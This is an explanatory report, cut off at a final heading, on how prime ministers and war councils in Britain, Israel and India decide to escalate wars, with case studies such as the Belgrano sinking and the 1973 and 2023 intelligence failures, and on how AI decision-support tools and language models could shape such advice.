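# How prime ministers and war councils decide to escalate, and what AI advice changes

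## What escalation is and where AI enters the decision

Escalation is a step that makes a war more intense or wider in a way that at least one side regards as significant. Bombing a city that the air force had so far left alone escalates a war, and so does sending troops into a neutral country. A few people usually make such decisions: the head of government, some ministers, and the military and intelligence chiefs who advise them. Governments call this group a war cabinet, a security cabinet or a national security council; this report calls them all war councils. Strategists worked out much of the theory of escalation during the Cold War, when they feared that a limited fight could end in a nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. Intelligence services already use artificial intelligence to collect and analyse information, and some scholars expect governments to consult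 it on the use of force itself.

The definition comes from *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study by RAND, an American research organisation. The US Air Force had asked for the study after a series of war games in which escalation ran out of control and surprised both players and controllers. *Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, uses the same wording.

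Whether an act counts as escalation depends largely on whether a side regards it as significant. In the Second World War, American submarines gradually destroyed Japan's merchant shipping and ruined its economy, but no single sinking changed the terms of the war. The atomic bombing of Hiroshima did change them. Leaders on both sides saw it as the start of a new phase, although by RAND's account the firebombing of Tokyo five months earlier had caused far more death and damage.

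### Kahn's ladder

Vertical escalation makes a war more intense, as when Germany brought poison gas to the Western Front in the First World War to break the deadlock of the trenches. Horizontal escalation widens a war. Iraq tried this in 1991 when it fired missiles at Israel, which was not fighting, in the hope of improving its position against the American-led coalition, but Israel stayed out. RAND adds political escalation, in which a state adopts more extreme aims or drops rules that protect civilians, and acknowledges that many acts fit several labels.

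The best-known image of escalation is the ladder that Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, described in *On Escalation* (1965). According to a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965), the ladder has 44 rungs and six thresholds. It runs from an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, to "spasm war", in which a nation fires everything it has. More than half of the rungs involve some use of nuclear weapons. Kahn saw escalation as a "competition in risk-taking", which a critic in The New York Review of Books likened to the teenage game of chicken. Either side could usually win by trying harder if the other did not match the effort. So in the passages that the Hudson Institute has collected from Kahn's books, governments hold back mostly because they fear that the other side will react or overreact, and much less because of the drawbacks of the step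 itself.

A ladder puts every step in a single order, but nobody can say whether the first bombardment of a city ranks above or below the first gas attack on a military target. Lin-Greenberg (2023), in *Evaluating Escalation*, finds that drones and cyber weapons have made the ranking even harder. RAND also objects that "you cannot fall up a ladder". Climbing takes effort, whereas governments often slide into a bigger war, so RAND prefers the image of people crossing a steep ravine face with the worst outcome at the bottom. Kahn had partly anticipated this objection, since his ladder was a list of options and no government had to follow any path on it to the end. Even so, Echevarria (2021), in *War's Logic*, judges that Kahn argued "largely in vain" for orderly steps in escalation.

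### Schelling's thresholds

The economist Thomas Schelling asked why a war stops at one line and not at another. Enemies can seldom negotiate rules while they fight, so they bargain through what they do and refrain from doing, which can't convey detailed terms. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted at length in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), Schelling argued that only simple limits can work under these conditions. Using no nuclear weapons is a simple limit, but a limit of ten raises the question of why not eleven. A river or a national border works well because it is on everyone's map.

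A threshold is a limit that the sides recognise, such as a border, a type of target or a type of weapon, and crossing it counts as escalation. The Korean War offers a clear example. American aircraft never bombed airbases in China, and Chinese aircraft from Manchuria touched down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets, because the tacit rule was that raids came from North Korea. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) compared this with military aid, where a single company of American infantry would look like greater involvement in a war than $5 billion worth of fuel, ammunition and spare parts.

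Thresholds of this sort depend on what each side believes and expects the other to believe, and a government can weaken them. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, complained in 1953 of a "false distinction" between atomic and other weapons and wanted to remove the taboo. Schelling warned that an official who wants to remove a threshold may break it when it hardly matters, so that it will be gone by the time it does. Kahn, who was more willing than most to discuss nuclear war, also advised governments to preserve their existing thresholds, because they can seldom restore one after breaking it.

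The size of a step in tonnes or kilometres gives a war council's advisers, human or machine, little guidance on how the enemy will take it. RAND observes that a government may not form beliefs about a threshold until somebody crosses it, and that American leaders themselves could not be sure how they would respond to an attack on their satellites. In such cases an AI can't find the answer by reading more records, because the answer doesn't exist yet.

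### Choosing a wider war, and sliding into one

The resort to force is a state's decision to begin using armed force. The United Nations Charter prohibits it, apart from explicit exceptions, and international humanitarian law governs how the state fights afterwards. Escalating a war may or may not involve a new resort to force. Heavier bombing of the same enemy continues the existing war, while attacking a new country widens that war and is also a new resort to force.

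Leaders do not choose every escalation, either. RAND sorts the cases by what the people involved intended:

- **Deliberate.** A government knows that a step will or may escalate the war and takes it anyway. Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to strangle the British economy, and brought the United States into the war far sooner than it had expected.
- **Inadvertent.** A government means to act but does not see that the act crosses the enemy's threshold. In 1995 NATO planners used cruise missiles against an air-defence target in Bosnia for purely practical reasons. Serbian leaders took the new weapon for a major escalation.
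- **Accidental.** Nobody in charge intended the act. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities.

China's entry into the Korean War in late 1950 is the gravest of RAND's cases of inadvertent escalation. As United Nations forces drove north, officials considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. Beijing had tried to signal that it would, but too subtly, and did not realise that Washington had missed the message. Later work in Chinese records suggests that the line that mattered was the 38th parallel, the old boundary between the two Koreas, rather than the Yalu River on the Chinese border, as historians had long believed. The troops had crossed the parallel well before they neared the Yalu. The Yalu did serve as a limit in the air war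 that followed, as Schelling said, but a boundary that seems obvious to one side may not be the one whose crossing leads the other to fight.

Each kind of escalation also needs a different remedy. A government can deter a deliberate step with threats or rewards. Threats don't help when the other side doesn't realize that a step is escalatory; preventing that requires information about where the thresholds lie. To prevent accidents, leaders rely on training, discipline and rules of engagement, the orders that specify when, where and against whom armed forces may use force.

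### From a report to an order

Other people do a good deal of work before a war council can choose. The decision involves a series of steps, each of which depends on the earlier ones.

| Link | Who acts | What AI does or could do |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | Intelligence services, armed forces, embassies | Sort and translate material, flag unusual activity |
| Assessment | Intelligence analysts and their chiefs | Summarise reports, estimate what an adversary will do |
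| Options | Military planners and commanders | Draft and compare courses of action |
| Deliberation | The leader, ministers and senior advisers | Answer questions, set out objections |
| Decision | The person or body with legal authority | Recommend; in automated self-defence, act without a fresh decision |
| Order | Ministers and commanders | Help to turn the decision into detailed plans |
| Later review | Parliaments, inquiries, courts | Supply records of what the system produced |

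Real decisions are less orderly than this chain, because leaders send planners back for another option and new reports arrive in the middle of a meeting. But the chain does show how much influence people outside the room have. Staff officers write each course of action, a military plan that leaders receive as one of several options, long before a minister reads it. RAND held that air commanders and their staffs therefore have a duty to tell policymakers the escalation risks of each one. It also found that both American and Chinese military doctrine emphasized surprise, speed and deep strikes, with little attention to how an enemy might react in a limited war. A computer program that ranked plans by military effect alone would also neglect the enemy's reaction.

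### How a machine produces a recommendation

A decision-support system is software that gives people analysis, predictions or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. Armed forces have long used such systems. The newer ones rely on machine learning, in which the software extracts patterns from data and applies them to new cases instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

A language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text so that it can answer questions and draft analysis in ordinary language. In *Technology and tactics*, Assaad and Williams (2026) use the sentence "I am free" to explain how a model learns from the order of words. The model makes a prediction, a formula called a loss function measures how far the prediction was from the real text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers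 to reduce the error. Developers repeat this across all the training text, much of it from the internet. Many then add a stage in which people score the model's answers and the training rewards the kind they prefer.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, describe how a military user might use such a model. A staff officer at the American command for Europe gives the model data about recent Russian troop movements and asks it to suggest ways of deterring an attack. The officer's request is the prompt. Some systems also search a store of documents for related passages and add them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval. The model uses all this text to calculate a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The software selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

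A setting called temperature controls how often the software selects a less likely word. Suppose the memo has reached "The movement is most likely", and the model gives "routine" a probability of 60%, "defensive" 30% and "offensive" 10%. At a temperature of 1, the software uses these probabilities unchanged, and one memo in ten goes on to describe preparations for an attack. At a temperature of T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. With T at 0.5, the probabilities become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and about one memo in fifty describes preparations for an attack. The officer probably asks only once, and can't tell from a single memo that the software could have written the others.

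A low temperature makes the output more repeatable but not more accurate. Suppose the troops were on a yearly exercise and the one report that mentioned it never reached the file. The model cannot detect that the report is missing. It can still produce a well-organised memo with a threat, three options and a recommendation, because it has processed many memos like it. Elbaum and Panter list false statements and omissions among the risks of using these models in strategy.

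Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"?*, argue more harshly that language models "always make things up" because they are built to produce probable text, not to seek truth, and that the result sometimes matches reality. This is a fair account of the basic mechanism, but it understates the models' reliability. A prediction drawn from enough accurate text is often correct, and Assaad and Williams say newer models predict much better on unfamiliar data than their predecessors did. Still, a war council will have trouble telling a good memo from a bad one, because both read equally well. In many other fields a user can check the answer before acting on it, but Assaad and Williams point out that a realistic test of a military system may have to wait until leaders have decided and the consequences have followed.

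### Two routes to the use of force

Toni Erskine of the Australian National University and Steven Miller of Harvard have led much of the research on AI in decisions to go to war, as opposed to AI on the battlefield. They distinguish two ways AI could affect the resort to force.

One is automated self-defence, in which a government authorises a system in advance to answer an attack without a further human decision. Erskine and Miller mention automatic responses to cyber attacks, and unintended escalation in encounters between uncrewed submarines or aircraft. Leaders still make the political choice, but they make it when they approve the system and its limits, without knowing the circumstances in which it will act.

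The other route is decision support, in which the system supplies a prediction or a recommendation and people make the final decision on whether to use force. The system may replace some of the advisers who once did that work. Erskine and Miller also worry that leaders will defer to the output, especially if they mistake fluent text for considered judgement. They write about the start of wars, but the distinction between the two routes applies equally well to escalation, because the same council weighs the same kinds of advice once the fighting has begun.

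Erskine and Miller's *AI and the Decision to Go to War* (2024) described AI's influence on decisions to start wars as limited and indirect. By January 2026, Erskine and Miller considered a more direct role "imminent and inevitable", because AI is spreading in other fields and states are under pressure to keep up with rivals. These are good reasons to think a more direct role is likely, but weaker reasons to think it is inevitable. That same month, Assaad and Williams wrote that they knew of no AI decision-support system being used directly in decisions to resort to force.

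AI already influences these decisions indirectly, because intelligence services use it to collect and analyse the material they use to brief leaders. A minister who never uses such a system may still read conclusions that depend on it. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic and the data firm Palantir agreed to offer Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies, and Palantir promised that this would improve intelligence analysis and help officials make decisions.

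Assaad and Williams describe a hypothetical future system in which one set of models monitors sensors for missile launches and other departures from peacetime conditions, while another searches intelligence, news reports and transcripts for anything unusual. Their findings feed a threat analysis that goes to both the leader and a third set of models, which proposes strategies for using force. If the analysis is wrong, the leader receives the error both in the analysis itself and as the premise of every proposed strategy, and the two will appear to confirm each other.

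## Who has the power to escalate a war

In Britain, Israel and India, a small group of ministers can escalate a war, and no law requires parliament to approve the decision first. In each country, the prime minister governs with a cabinet that parliament can remove, and military chiefs advise but do not make the final decision. The countries differ in how much of this they have written down and in how many colleagues a prime minister needs to consult.

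### Britain: a royal power and a convention

The British government's power to send forces into combat is a royal prerogative, one of the powers that ministers inherited from the Crown. The Institute for Government's *Parliamentary approval for military action* (2024) concludes that a prime minister therefore has a constitutional right to authorise military action without a vote. The UK Government's 2007 paper *The Governance of Britain* conceded that the House of Commons had no legally required role and that ministers largely set the terms of any debate.

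Tony Blair put the invasion of Iraq to a Commons vote in 2003. In 2011 the British government accepted a convention that the Commons should have a chance to debate before ministers commit troops, except in an emergency. In August 2013 David Cameron lost a vote on intervening in Syria by 285 to 272 and dropped the plan. According to the Hansard Society, no prime minister had lost a vote on military action since Lord North in 1782.

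Later prime ministers made more use of the exceptions. Theresa May ordered strikes on Syrian chemical weapons facilities in April 2018 and informed the Commons afterwards. In January 2024 British forces struck the Houthis in Yemen late on a Thursday. Parliament did not sit the next day, but the Institute for Government points out that ministers had obviously been considering the strikes for days.

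Michael Fallon, the defence secretary, refused in 2016 to turn the convention into law. He argued that nobody could predict the situations British forces would face, that a precise rule would limit their flexibility, and that opponents might take ministers to court (Parallel Parliament, 2016). This is a good argument about a sudden attack on British troops, but a weaker one about a strike that officials have been planning all week. In 2019 a Commons committee concluded that the power should stay with the government, but that the public and MPs now expect ministers to seek approval first wherever possible, according to UK Parliament's summary of its report.

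The convention's wording covers the commitment of troops, so even under a strict version, a government that has already sent them could escalate by using heavier weapons or choosing new targets without going back to the Commons.

Within government, the prime minister usually works through the National Security Council, a committee of senior ministers that intelligence and military chiefs also attend. The council can stop a prime minister. On 27 February 2026, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, it discussed an American request to use British bases. The Spectator reported that Keir Starmer saw a case for agreeing, but that Ed Miliband, Rachel Reeves and Yvette Cooper blocked it. The account comes from a leak, and Reuters (2026) reported that the government opened an inquiry into it. Starmer soon allowed the Americans to use the bases for what the government called defensive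 strikes on Iranian missiles. He explained the decision to the Commons after making it, in *Prime Minister's Oral Statement on Iran* (Starmer, 2026). A private member's bill, the *Military Action (Parliamentary Approval) (No. 2) Bill*, proposed that such use of bases should also require MPs' approval.

### Israel: section 40

Israel has a series of basic laws instead of a single constitution. Section 40 of the Knesset's *Basic-Law* (2001) on the government forbids the state to start a war, or a significant military operation that is "liable to lead, at a level of probability close to certainty, to war", without a decision by the government, meaning the full cabinet. The government may delegate this power to a ministerial committee, in practice the security cabinet. That committee can use it only if the prime minister decides that state security or foreign relations, including the need for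 secrecy, call for the smaller group.

Ministers must then notify the Foreign Affairs and Defence Committee of the Knesset, the Israeli parliament, as soon as possible. If the security cabinet made the decision, the notice goes to the full government and to a subcommittee of that Knesset committee. The prime minister must also inform the whole Knesset. None of these bodies votes on the decision.

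The power to delegate dates from 2018, and for a few weeks that year the law went much further. *Who Will Make the Decision?* (2018), from the Tel Aviv research institute INSS, traces the change to a committee led by Yaakov Amidror, a former head of Israel's National Security Council. The first draft of the law let the security cabinet decide in place of the full government. Some Knesset members wanted to require at least half of the security cabinet to be present. According to JISS, a Jerusalem institute, Avi Dichter, who chaired the Knesset committee, objected that this might make quick decisions difficult.

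On 30 April 2018 the Knesset voted 62 to 41 for a version of the law that allowed the prime minister and the defence minister to act alone in "extreme conditions", which the law did not define (JTA, 2018). INSS objected, arguing that more than two elected people should bear the responsibility for a war and that at least the whole security cabinet should take part in the decision. On 23 May the security cabinet agreed to withdraw the clause (Tuchfeld, 2018, *Cabinet nixes amendment allowing prime minister, defense minister to declare war*). The Knesset then repealed it by 77 votes to 16, according to Ynetnews.

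The near-certainty test gives intelligence assessments an unusual legal role, because who must decide depends on a forecast of what the enemy will do. If analysts put the chance of war at 60%, a prime minister could argue that the operation falls outside the rule and under section 40(b), which leaves the state free to take other military action in its own defence. An AI system that produced the estimate would influence who makes the decision as well as what they decide. Automated self-defence would probably also come under section 40(b).

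### India: a committee under the cabinet's own rules

The Indian Constitution gives supreme command of the armed forces to the president, who acts on the advice of the council of ministers. In practice, the Cabinet Committee on Security decides. Its members are the prime minister and the ministers of defence, home affairs, finance and external affairs. The committee exists under the government's Transaction of Business Rules of 1961, not an act of parliament, and rule 12 lets the prime minister permit or condone departures from those rules. An Indian prime minister who needs to act quickly therefore has roughly the freedom that the Knesset granted and then withdrew in 2018.

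The ministers answer collectively to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, but no law requires them to hold a vote before or after military action. The Chief of the Defence Staff, a post India created at the end of 2019, advises the defence minister and attends the committee by invitation.

| | Who decides | Vote in parliament | Who must be told | Where the military chief sits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
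| United Kingdom | Prime minister and cabinet, often through the National Security Council | Not required by law; by convention, a chance to debate before troops go, except in an emergency | The Commons, by convention | Attends the council as an adviser |
| Israel | The government, or the security cabinet if the government has delegated the power | None | A Knesset committee or subcommittee, then the whole Knesset; also the full government if the security cabinet decided | Attends as an adviser, under the government's authority |
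| India | Prime minister and the Cabinet Committee on Security | None required | Nobody in particular by law | Attends by invitation as an adviser |

In the United States, Congress has the power to declare war, but presidents have long ordered attacks as commander-in-chief and reported to Congress afterwards. Just Security's *The United Kingdom's Use of Force Against Iran* quotes one such report, the White House's "War Powers Report" on Iran. The president's National Security Council only advises, and its members cannot outvote the president. If they all resigned, the president would remain in office, whereas a prime minister who loses the support of senior colleagues may not.

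### What ministers approve

Advisers usually ask a war council to approve a specific proposal, and rarely ask whether it wants to escalate. The form of the request affects how much the council gets to decide.

A new operation is the most visible form of escalation. It comes with a plan, an aim and an estimate of the forces required, and rules about notifying parliament fit it best. A change in the rules of engagement looks smaller, since a few added lines may be enough to let a commander attack another type of ship or attack in another area of sea. But the limits it removes are often thresholds that the enemy has been relying on.

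Leaders can delegate escalation by deciding that the armed forces will act and letting commanders choose how. India did this in 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April. The next day the Cabinet Committee on Security took diplomatic measures against Pakistan, which India blamed for the attack, and suspended the treaty that divides the waters of the Indus. On 29 April the prime minister, Narendra Modi, met the defence minister, the national security adviser, the Chief of the Defence Staff and the three service chiefs, and told them that the armed forces had complete freedom to decide the manner, targets and timing of the response.

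On 7 May, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir that it described as terrorist camps, and stressed that it had not hit Pakistani military facilities. Over the next three days the two countries attacked each other's military sites, including air bases, until they agreed to stop on 10 May. After violations that night, India's army chief delegated further, giving commanders on the western border full authority to respond to any more.

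Indian officers have since disagreed in public about how free the commanders were. A naval officer serving as defence attaché in Indonesia said in June 2025 that political leaders had initially forbidden attacks on military sites and air defences, and that the air force had lost aircraft as a result. The Indian embassy said his remarks had been taken out of context. In August the head of the air force said there had been no such restrictions. Attacking certain types of target can itself cross a threshold, so if the naval officer was right, ministers chose which thresholds to cross and delegated the rest, whereas if the air chief was right, they left that political choice to the military as well.

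Automated self-defence resembles this kind of delegation. However, a commander who sees that circumstances have changed can telephone the minister, while an automated system can alert the minister only if its designers have provided for it.

### The General Belgrano, 2 May 1982

The best-documented change of rules took place a month after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic. Britain had sent a naval task force and declared a total exclusion zone, in which it would attack Argentine ships and aircraft within 200 nautical miles of the islands. On 23 April, it had also warned Argentina that warships threatening the task force would meet an "appropriate response". The Argentine cruiser General Belgrano was sailing just outside the zone with two destroyers armed with Exocet anti-ship missiles. The British submarine HMS Conqueror had sighted the group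 on 1 May and was following it.

According to a history by GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, the navy had the Argentine battle plan, which GCHQ had intercepted a week earlier. The plan called for attacks from several directions at once. Admiral Sandy Woodward, the task force commander, did not know where the Argentine aircraft carrier was, and he feared that the cruiser would also escape over the Burdwood Bank, a stretch of shallow water where a submarine could not easily follow.

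The submarine Conqueror took its orders from naval headquarters at Northwood, near London, not from Woodward. Early on 2 May, Woodward nevertheless sent it an order to attack. As he had expected, Northwood did not pass the order on, but within hours his signal had forced ministers to consider whether to attack.

They met at Chequers, the prime minister's country house, where the war cabinet was gathering for Sunday lunch. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Falklands* (2012), a catalogue entry for the official record, gives the time as 12.45 pm and lists eight people:

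- Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister
- William Whitelaw, the home secretary and deputy prime minister
- John Nott, the defence secretary
- Cecil Parkinson, a minister without a large department
- Michael Havers, the attorney general
- Admiral Terence Lewin, the Chief of the Defence Staff
- Admiral John Fieldhouse, the commander of the fleet
- Antony Acland, the senior official at the Foreign Office

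Francis Pym, the foreign secretary, was in the United States.

Two days earlier, ministers had given permission to attack the Argentine aircraft carrier outside the exclusion zone if it threatened the task force. The admirals now wanted the same permission for every Argentine warship. In *Decision to sink the Belgrano*, Thatcher (1993) recalled that once Fieldhouse had given his advice, it was clear what the ministers had to do.

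They agreed at about 1 pm. The Guardian later described a 20-minute meeting in an ante-room, and reported that some in Whitehall suspected the navy had wanted to "bounce" ministers into the decision. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's catalogue entry *Falklands* (2017) records that Acland's account of the decision was passed on by telephone at 1.30 pm, so the discussion can hardly have lasted more than 45 minutes.

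Northwood sent the order at 1.30 pm. A storm had damaged one of Conqueror's radio masts, and the submarine needed about two hours to get a readable copy. It confirmed receipt only after 5 pm and torpedoed the cruiser just before 8 pm. The sinking killed 323 people, almost half of the Argentines who died in the war.

Meanwhile, the Argentine admiral had postponed the attack and sent the ships west because the wind was too light for the carrier's aircraft to take off with enough fuel and bombs. The British did not learn of the postponement until after the sinking. Conqueror's crew could see that the cruiser was heading west, but the new rule applied whatever its course, and nobody asked ministers again.

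Thatcher, in *Letter to Denzil Davies MP (General Belgrano)*, argued that the *Belgrano*'s course was irrelevant because the ship was still a threat. Good evidence for this view comes from Enrique Molina Pico, a former head of the Argentine navy, who wrote in 2005 that the turn away was only temporary and that the ships were a danger to the British. In 1985 a majority of the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee found the attack justified and said that news of the change of course would not have warranted new orders. NZPA's *Belgrano sinking 'justified'* reports that the committee split six to four and that the minority called the decision "hasty and unjustifiable".

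The Argentine fleet went back to port and stayed there for the rest of the war. Britain lost support abroad because of the sinking. Thatcher recalled that Ireland called for an immediate meeting of the United Nations Security Council and that West Germany pressed for a ceasefire.

Even the official record of the decision is thin. According to a press report that Artepolítica reposted, the war cabinet's minutes do not mention it because an "ad hoc" group had made it on the margins of the main meeting. Parliament heard two days later, when Nott told the Commons that a submarine had detected the cruiser at 8 pm on 2 May (Hansard, 1982). That was the time of the attack, but Conqueror had been watching the ship since the day before.

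### Gaza City, August 2025

The Israeli security cabinet met on the evening of 7 August 2025 to discuss capturing Gaza City, one of the few parts of the Gaza Strip that the army did not control. The cabinet had approved the war under section 40 in October 2023, so this was a new operation within an existing war. Hours before the meeting, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told an American television channel that Israel intended to take control of the whole territory.

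Eyal Zamir, the Israeli army's chief of staff, opposed the plan. He warned that an assault on the city would endanger the hostages Hamas held there, about 20 of whom Israel believed to be alive, and exhaust troops and reservists after nearly two years of war. The army proposed instead to surround the city and carry out raids without occupying it.

After meeting for about ten hours, a majority of ministers approved the capture of Gaza City early on 8 August. This was less than Netanyahu had announced on television but more than Zamir had advised. They also adopted five conditions for ending the war, including the disarmament of Hamas and Israeli security control of the Gaza Strip. Netanyahu's office said a decisive majority of ministers believed the alternative would neither defeat Hamas nor bring back the hostages.

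Israeli law places the chief of staff under the government's authority, so Zamir could not veto its plan and went on to carry it out. On the day of the decision, Germany suspended exports of weapons that Israel could use in Gaza. The army called up about 60,000 reservists and began its main ground attack in mid-September. A ceasefire took effect on 10 October, before the army had taken the whole city, so it is unknown whether Zamir's own plan would have worked better.

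### What a council adds to a single leader

A council should bring in information that the leader and the military chiefs lack. Pym, the person best placed to do so, was not at Chequers. On 1 and 2 May the American secretary of state was showing him a peace plan from Peru, and by Thatcher's account nobody at Chequers knew about it. Pym had also asked in writing on 1 May whether Argentina needed a further warning, according to Hansard (1984). Acland could speak for the Foreign Office, but he was an official among ministers. Thatcher thought the Peruvian plan was too similar to one Argentina had just rejected to make a difference. She may be right, but the group made its decision without considering the plan.

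Those who take part in the decision also share responsibility for it, which INSS valued in the Israeli case. Shared responsibility gives ministers a reason to ask questions, because each of them will have to defend the decision. Consent constrains a leader only if ministers can withhold it. The British ministers who blocked Starmer's preferred answer in February 2026 could do so because a prime minister cannot easily dismiss a home secretary, foreign secretary or chancellor on the eve of a war.

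The most obvious drawback of a council is delay. Fallon cited the need for speed in defending the British convention, and Dichter cited it in objecting to a quorum. The timings of 2 May 1982 do not support this argument very well. Ministers used at most 45 minutes of the seven hours between the start of their meeting and the sinking, and the radio link took up far more. Shortening their discussion with an AI system would have made almost no difference. If they had learned from such a system that the cruiser had turned around, they might have discussed the attack again, even if they reached the same decision.

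Councils sometimes only ratify what others have already decided. Michael Heseltine, who became defence secretary after the Falklands War, told the Commons that "no Prime Minister could have hesitated" given the advice to change the rules of engagement, according to Hansard. If so, the admirals had in effect made the decision when they framed the advice. Ministers had one proposal and a deadline they could not check. The same day, the admirals asked to send reinforcements on the liner QE2. Thatcher questioned whether it was wise to put so many people on one ship, but agreed as soon as the advisers said it was necessary.

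The Israeli ministers were much better placed to deliberate, because they had a rival plan, a military chief who argued against the prime minister in front of them, and a whole night for discussion. They were not just approving the army's advice, but they may have been just approving Netanyahu's, since he had announced the aim before they met.

Approving good advice can be right, and in 1985 the committee majority thought any other course on the Belgrano would have been a "dereliction of duty". But a council that has only one proposal, and no information except from the people who wrote it, will approve bad advice just as readily. The same would be true if a language model had drafted the proposal.

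## How intelligence becomes a judgement of the threat

A prime minister rarely sees raw intelligence. Before a war council discusses an enemy's next move, intelligence services reduce thousands of intercepted calls, satellite images and agents' reports to a few pages. Ministers may remember only one sentence, such as "an attack this month is unlikely". Each stage leaves out information, and ministers usually can't tell what is missing.

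Suppose a neighbouring army moves two divisions towards the border. The intelligence services decided long before the crisis which telephones to tap and which bases to photograph, and they will miss an order that a courier carries by hand. Nobody can read everything they collect, so software and junior staff select the reports that seem to matter. Analysts then interpret these reports. Photographs of tanks can't show whether the army plans an exercise or an invasion, so the analysts rely on what they already believe about the enemy's aims. Their chiefs, often from several agencies, agree on a text they can all sign. It gives the probability of an attack and, if they are careful, their confidence in that estimate.

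The probability analysts give an attack is separate from their confidence in that estimate. They may put the chance at 20% with high confidence because they can see that the enemy's fuel depots are empty. They may also put it at 20% with low confidence because their best source has stopped reporting. The low-confidence estimate should worry a prime minister more, since the next report could change it completely, but analysts would call an attack "unlikely" in both cases.

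People who agree on a word may not agree on what it means. In 1951 American analysts called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the text, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%. American intelligence agencies now follow a directive that assigns each phrase a range of probabilities, such as 1–5% for "almost no chance", 5–20% for "very unlikely" and 20–45% for "unlikely".

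### October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 2 pm on 6 October 1973, the Jewish fast day of Yom Kippur. Until early that morning, Israel's leaders had not expected a full-scale war. The state inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), found that Military Intelligence had received numerous warnings in the days before the attack and explained them away.

Before the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence analysts believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to cripple Israel's main airfields, and that Syria would attack only together with Egypt. This belief became known as "the conception". As long as the analysts thought Egypt lacked that air power, they could explain away any other report. They took Syria's build-up for a defensive deployment and Egypt's for an exercise like earlier ones, although neither country had ever massed such large forces along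 the front. The Agranat Commission later concluded that the conception was already obsolete by the time war broke out.

On 5 October, the day before the attack, the analysts' confidence began to waver, but they still rated the probability of war as "low" and even "lower than low". In April a good source had warned of a war that summer, and the intelligence chief had called the chances slim. "In our terminology slim chances mean 'will not happen'", David Elazar, the chief of staff, later explained, according to Ynet. Elazar also thought the probability was low, but the highest since 1967. A minister who read "low" in every assessment could not tell that the danger was growing.

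The intelligence chief had also promised the army that he would always give enough warning to call up the reserves. The commission found no grounds for such a promise, but the army had based its defence plans on it and had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular troops alone. The warning came at about 4.30 am on the day of the attack and wrongly put the start at 6 pm, so the army lost four more hours of preparation.

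Ministers had nothing to compare this assessment with, because Military Intelligence was the only body in the country that produced assessments. Keinon reports in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* that, according to the commission's declassified records, a Military Intelligence officer was reprimanded for warning of a Syrian attack. The commission decided that the defence minister had not been obliged to order precautions beyond those his generals recommended. That may be fair to the minister, but it also means that the whole government had adopted one department's mistaken belief.

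### October 2023

On 7 October 2023 militants led by Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza, killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostage. Israel already had Hamas's plan, which it called Jericho Wall, to overrun the army division around Gaza and attack Israeli territory. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* reports that Military Intelligence obtained an outline in 2018, which reached Netanyahu that year, and a much more detailed version in May 2022.

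Most senior officers who discussed the plan took it for a guide to the forces Hamas wanted to build, and did not expect Hamas to carry it out soon. In November 2022 the army's Southern Command, which is responsible for the Gaza border, produced a document of about 60 pages on a future campaign. Only one page discussed the possibility of a large assault above ground, and it used the word "raid" instead of "invasion". That word made the plan sound like the command's worst case, which involved several dozen attackers at six to eight points.

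Herzi Halevi became chief of staff in January 2023 and did not hear of the plan until after the attack. Some senior officers who reviewed it that year did not know that its core dated from 2018 and that the enemy had been developing the same idea for five years. People familiar with the inquiry told Ynet that commanders might have asked for more troops on the border if they had known this.

Two or three junior non-commissioned officers insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. One of them, known as "V.", served in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. Shortly before the attack, V. told senior intelligence officers in an email, reproduced by the American research institute IDA, that Hamas had rehearsed the plan: "It is no longer a plan only on paper". Southern Command had set up "red teams" to challenge the accepted view, but at the end of September they largely endorsed it, judging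 that the Hamas leader, Yahya Sinwar, was acting pragmatically and did not want to escalate. A red team adds little when it starts from the same reports and the same assumptions about the enemy.

The last signal came during the night. Israeli services noticed that 45 Israeli SIM cards had become active in Gaza, but a similar number had done so a year earlier and nothing had followed, according to Michigan Public's (2025) summary of findings by the Shin Bet, the domestic security service. The Shin Bet sent out an alert at 3.03 am, about three and a half hours before the attack began.

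Official inquiries into the October 7 attack have mostly blamed how Israel interpreted the intelligence it had. NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025) reports that the military's own summary describes a "fundamental misunderstanding" of Hamas, which officers assumed was neither interested in a large war nor preparing for one. It adds that Hamas encouraged this belief through deception. The German broadcaster DW reports that nobody seriously challenged the assessment for years. According to Israel National News, a committee led by retired general Sami Turgeman found that a lack of intelligence did not cause the surprise.

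These inquiries cover the armed forces and the Shin Bet. Helm (2026) points out in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* that by the third anniversary of the attack, no state commission had examined what ministers knew and what they asked. JNS (2026) reports in *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* that the army honoured V. that month for "intellectual courage".

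### Searching, translating and summarising

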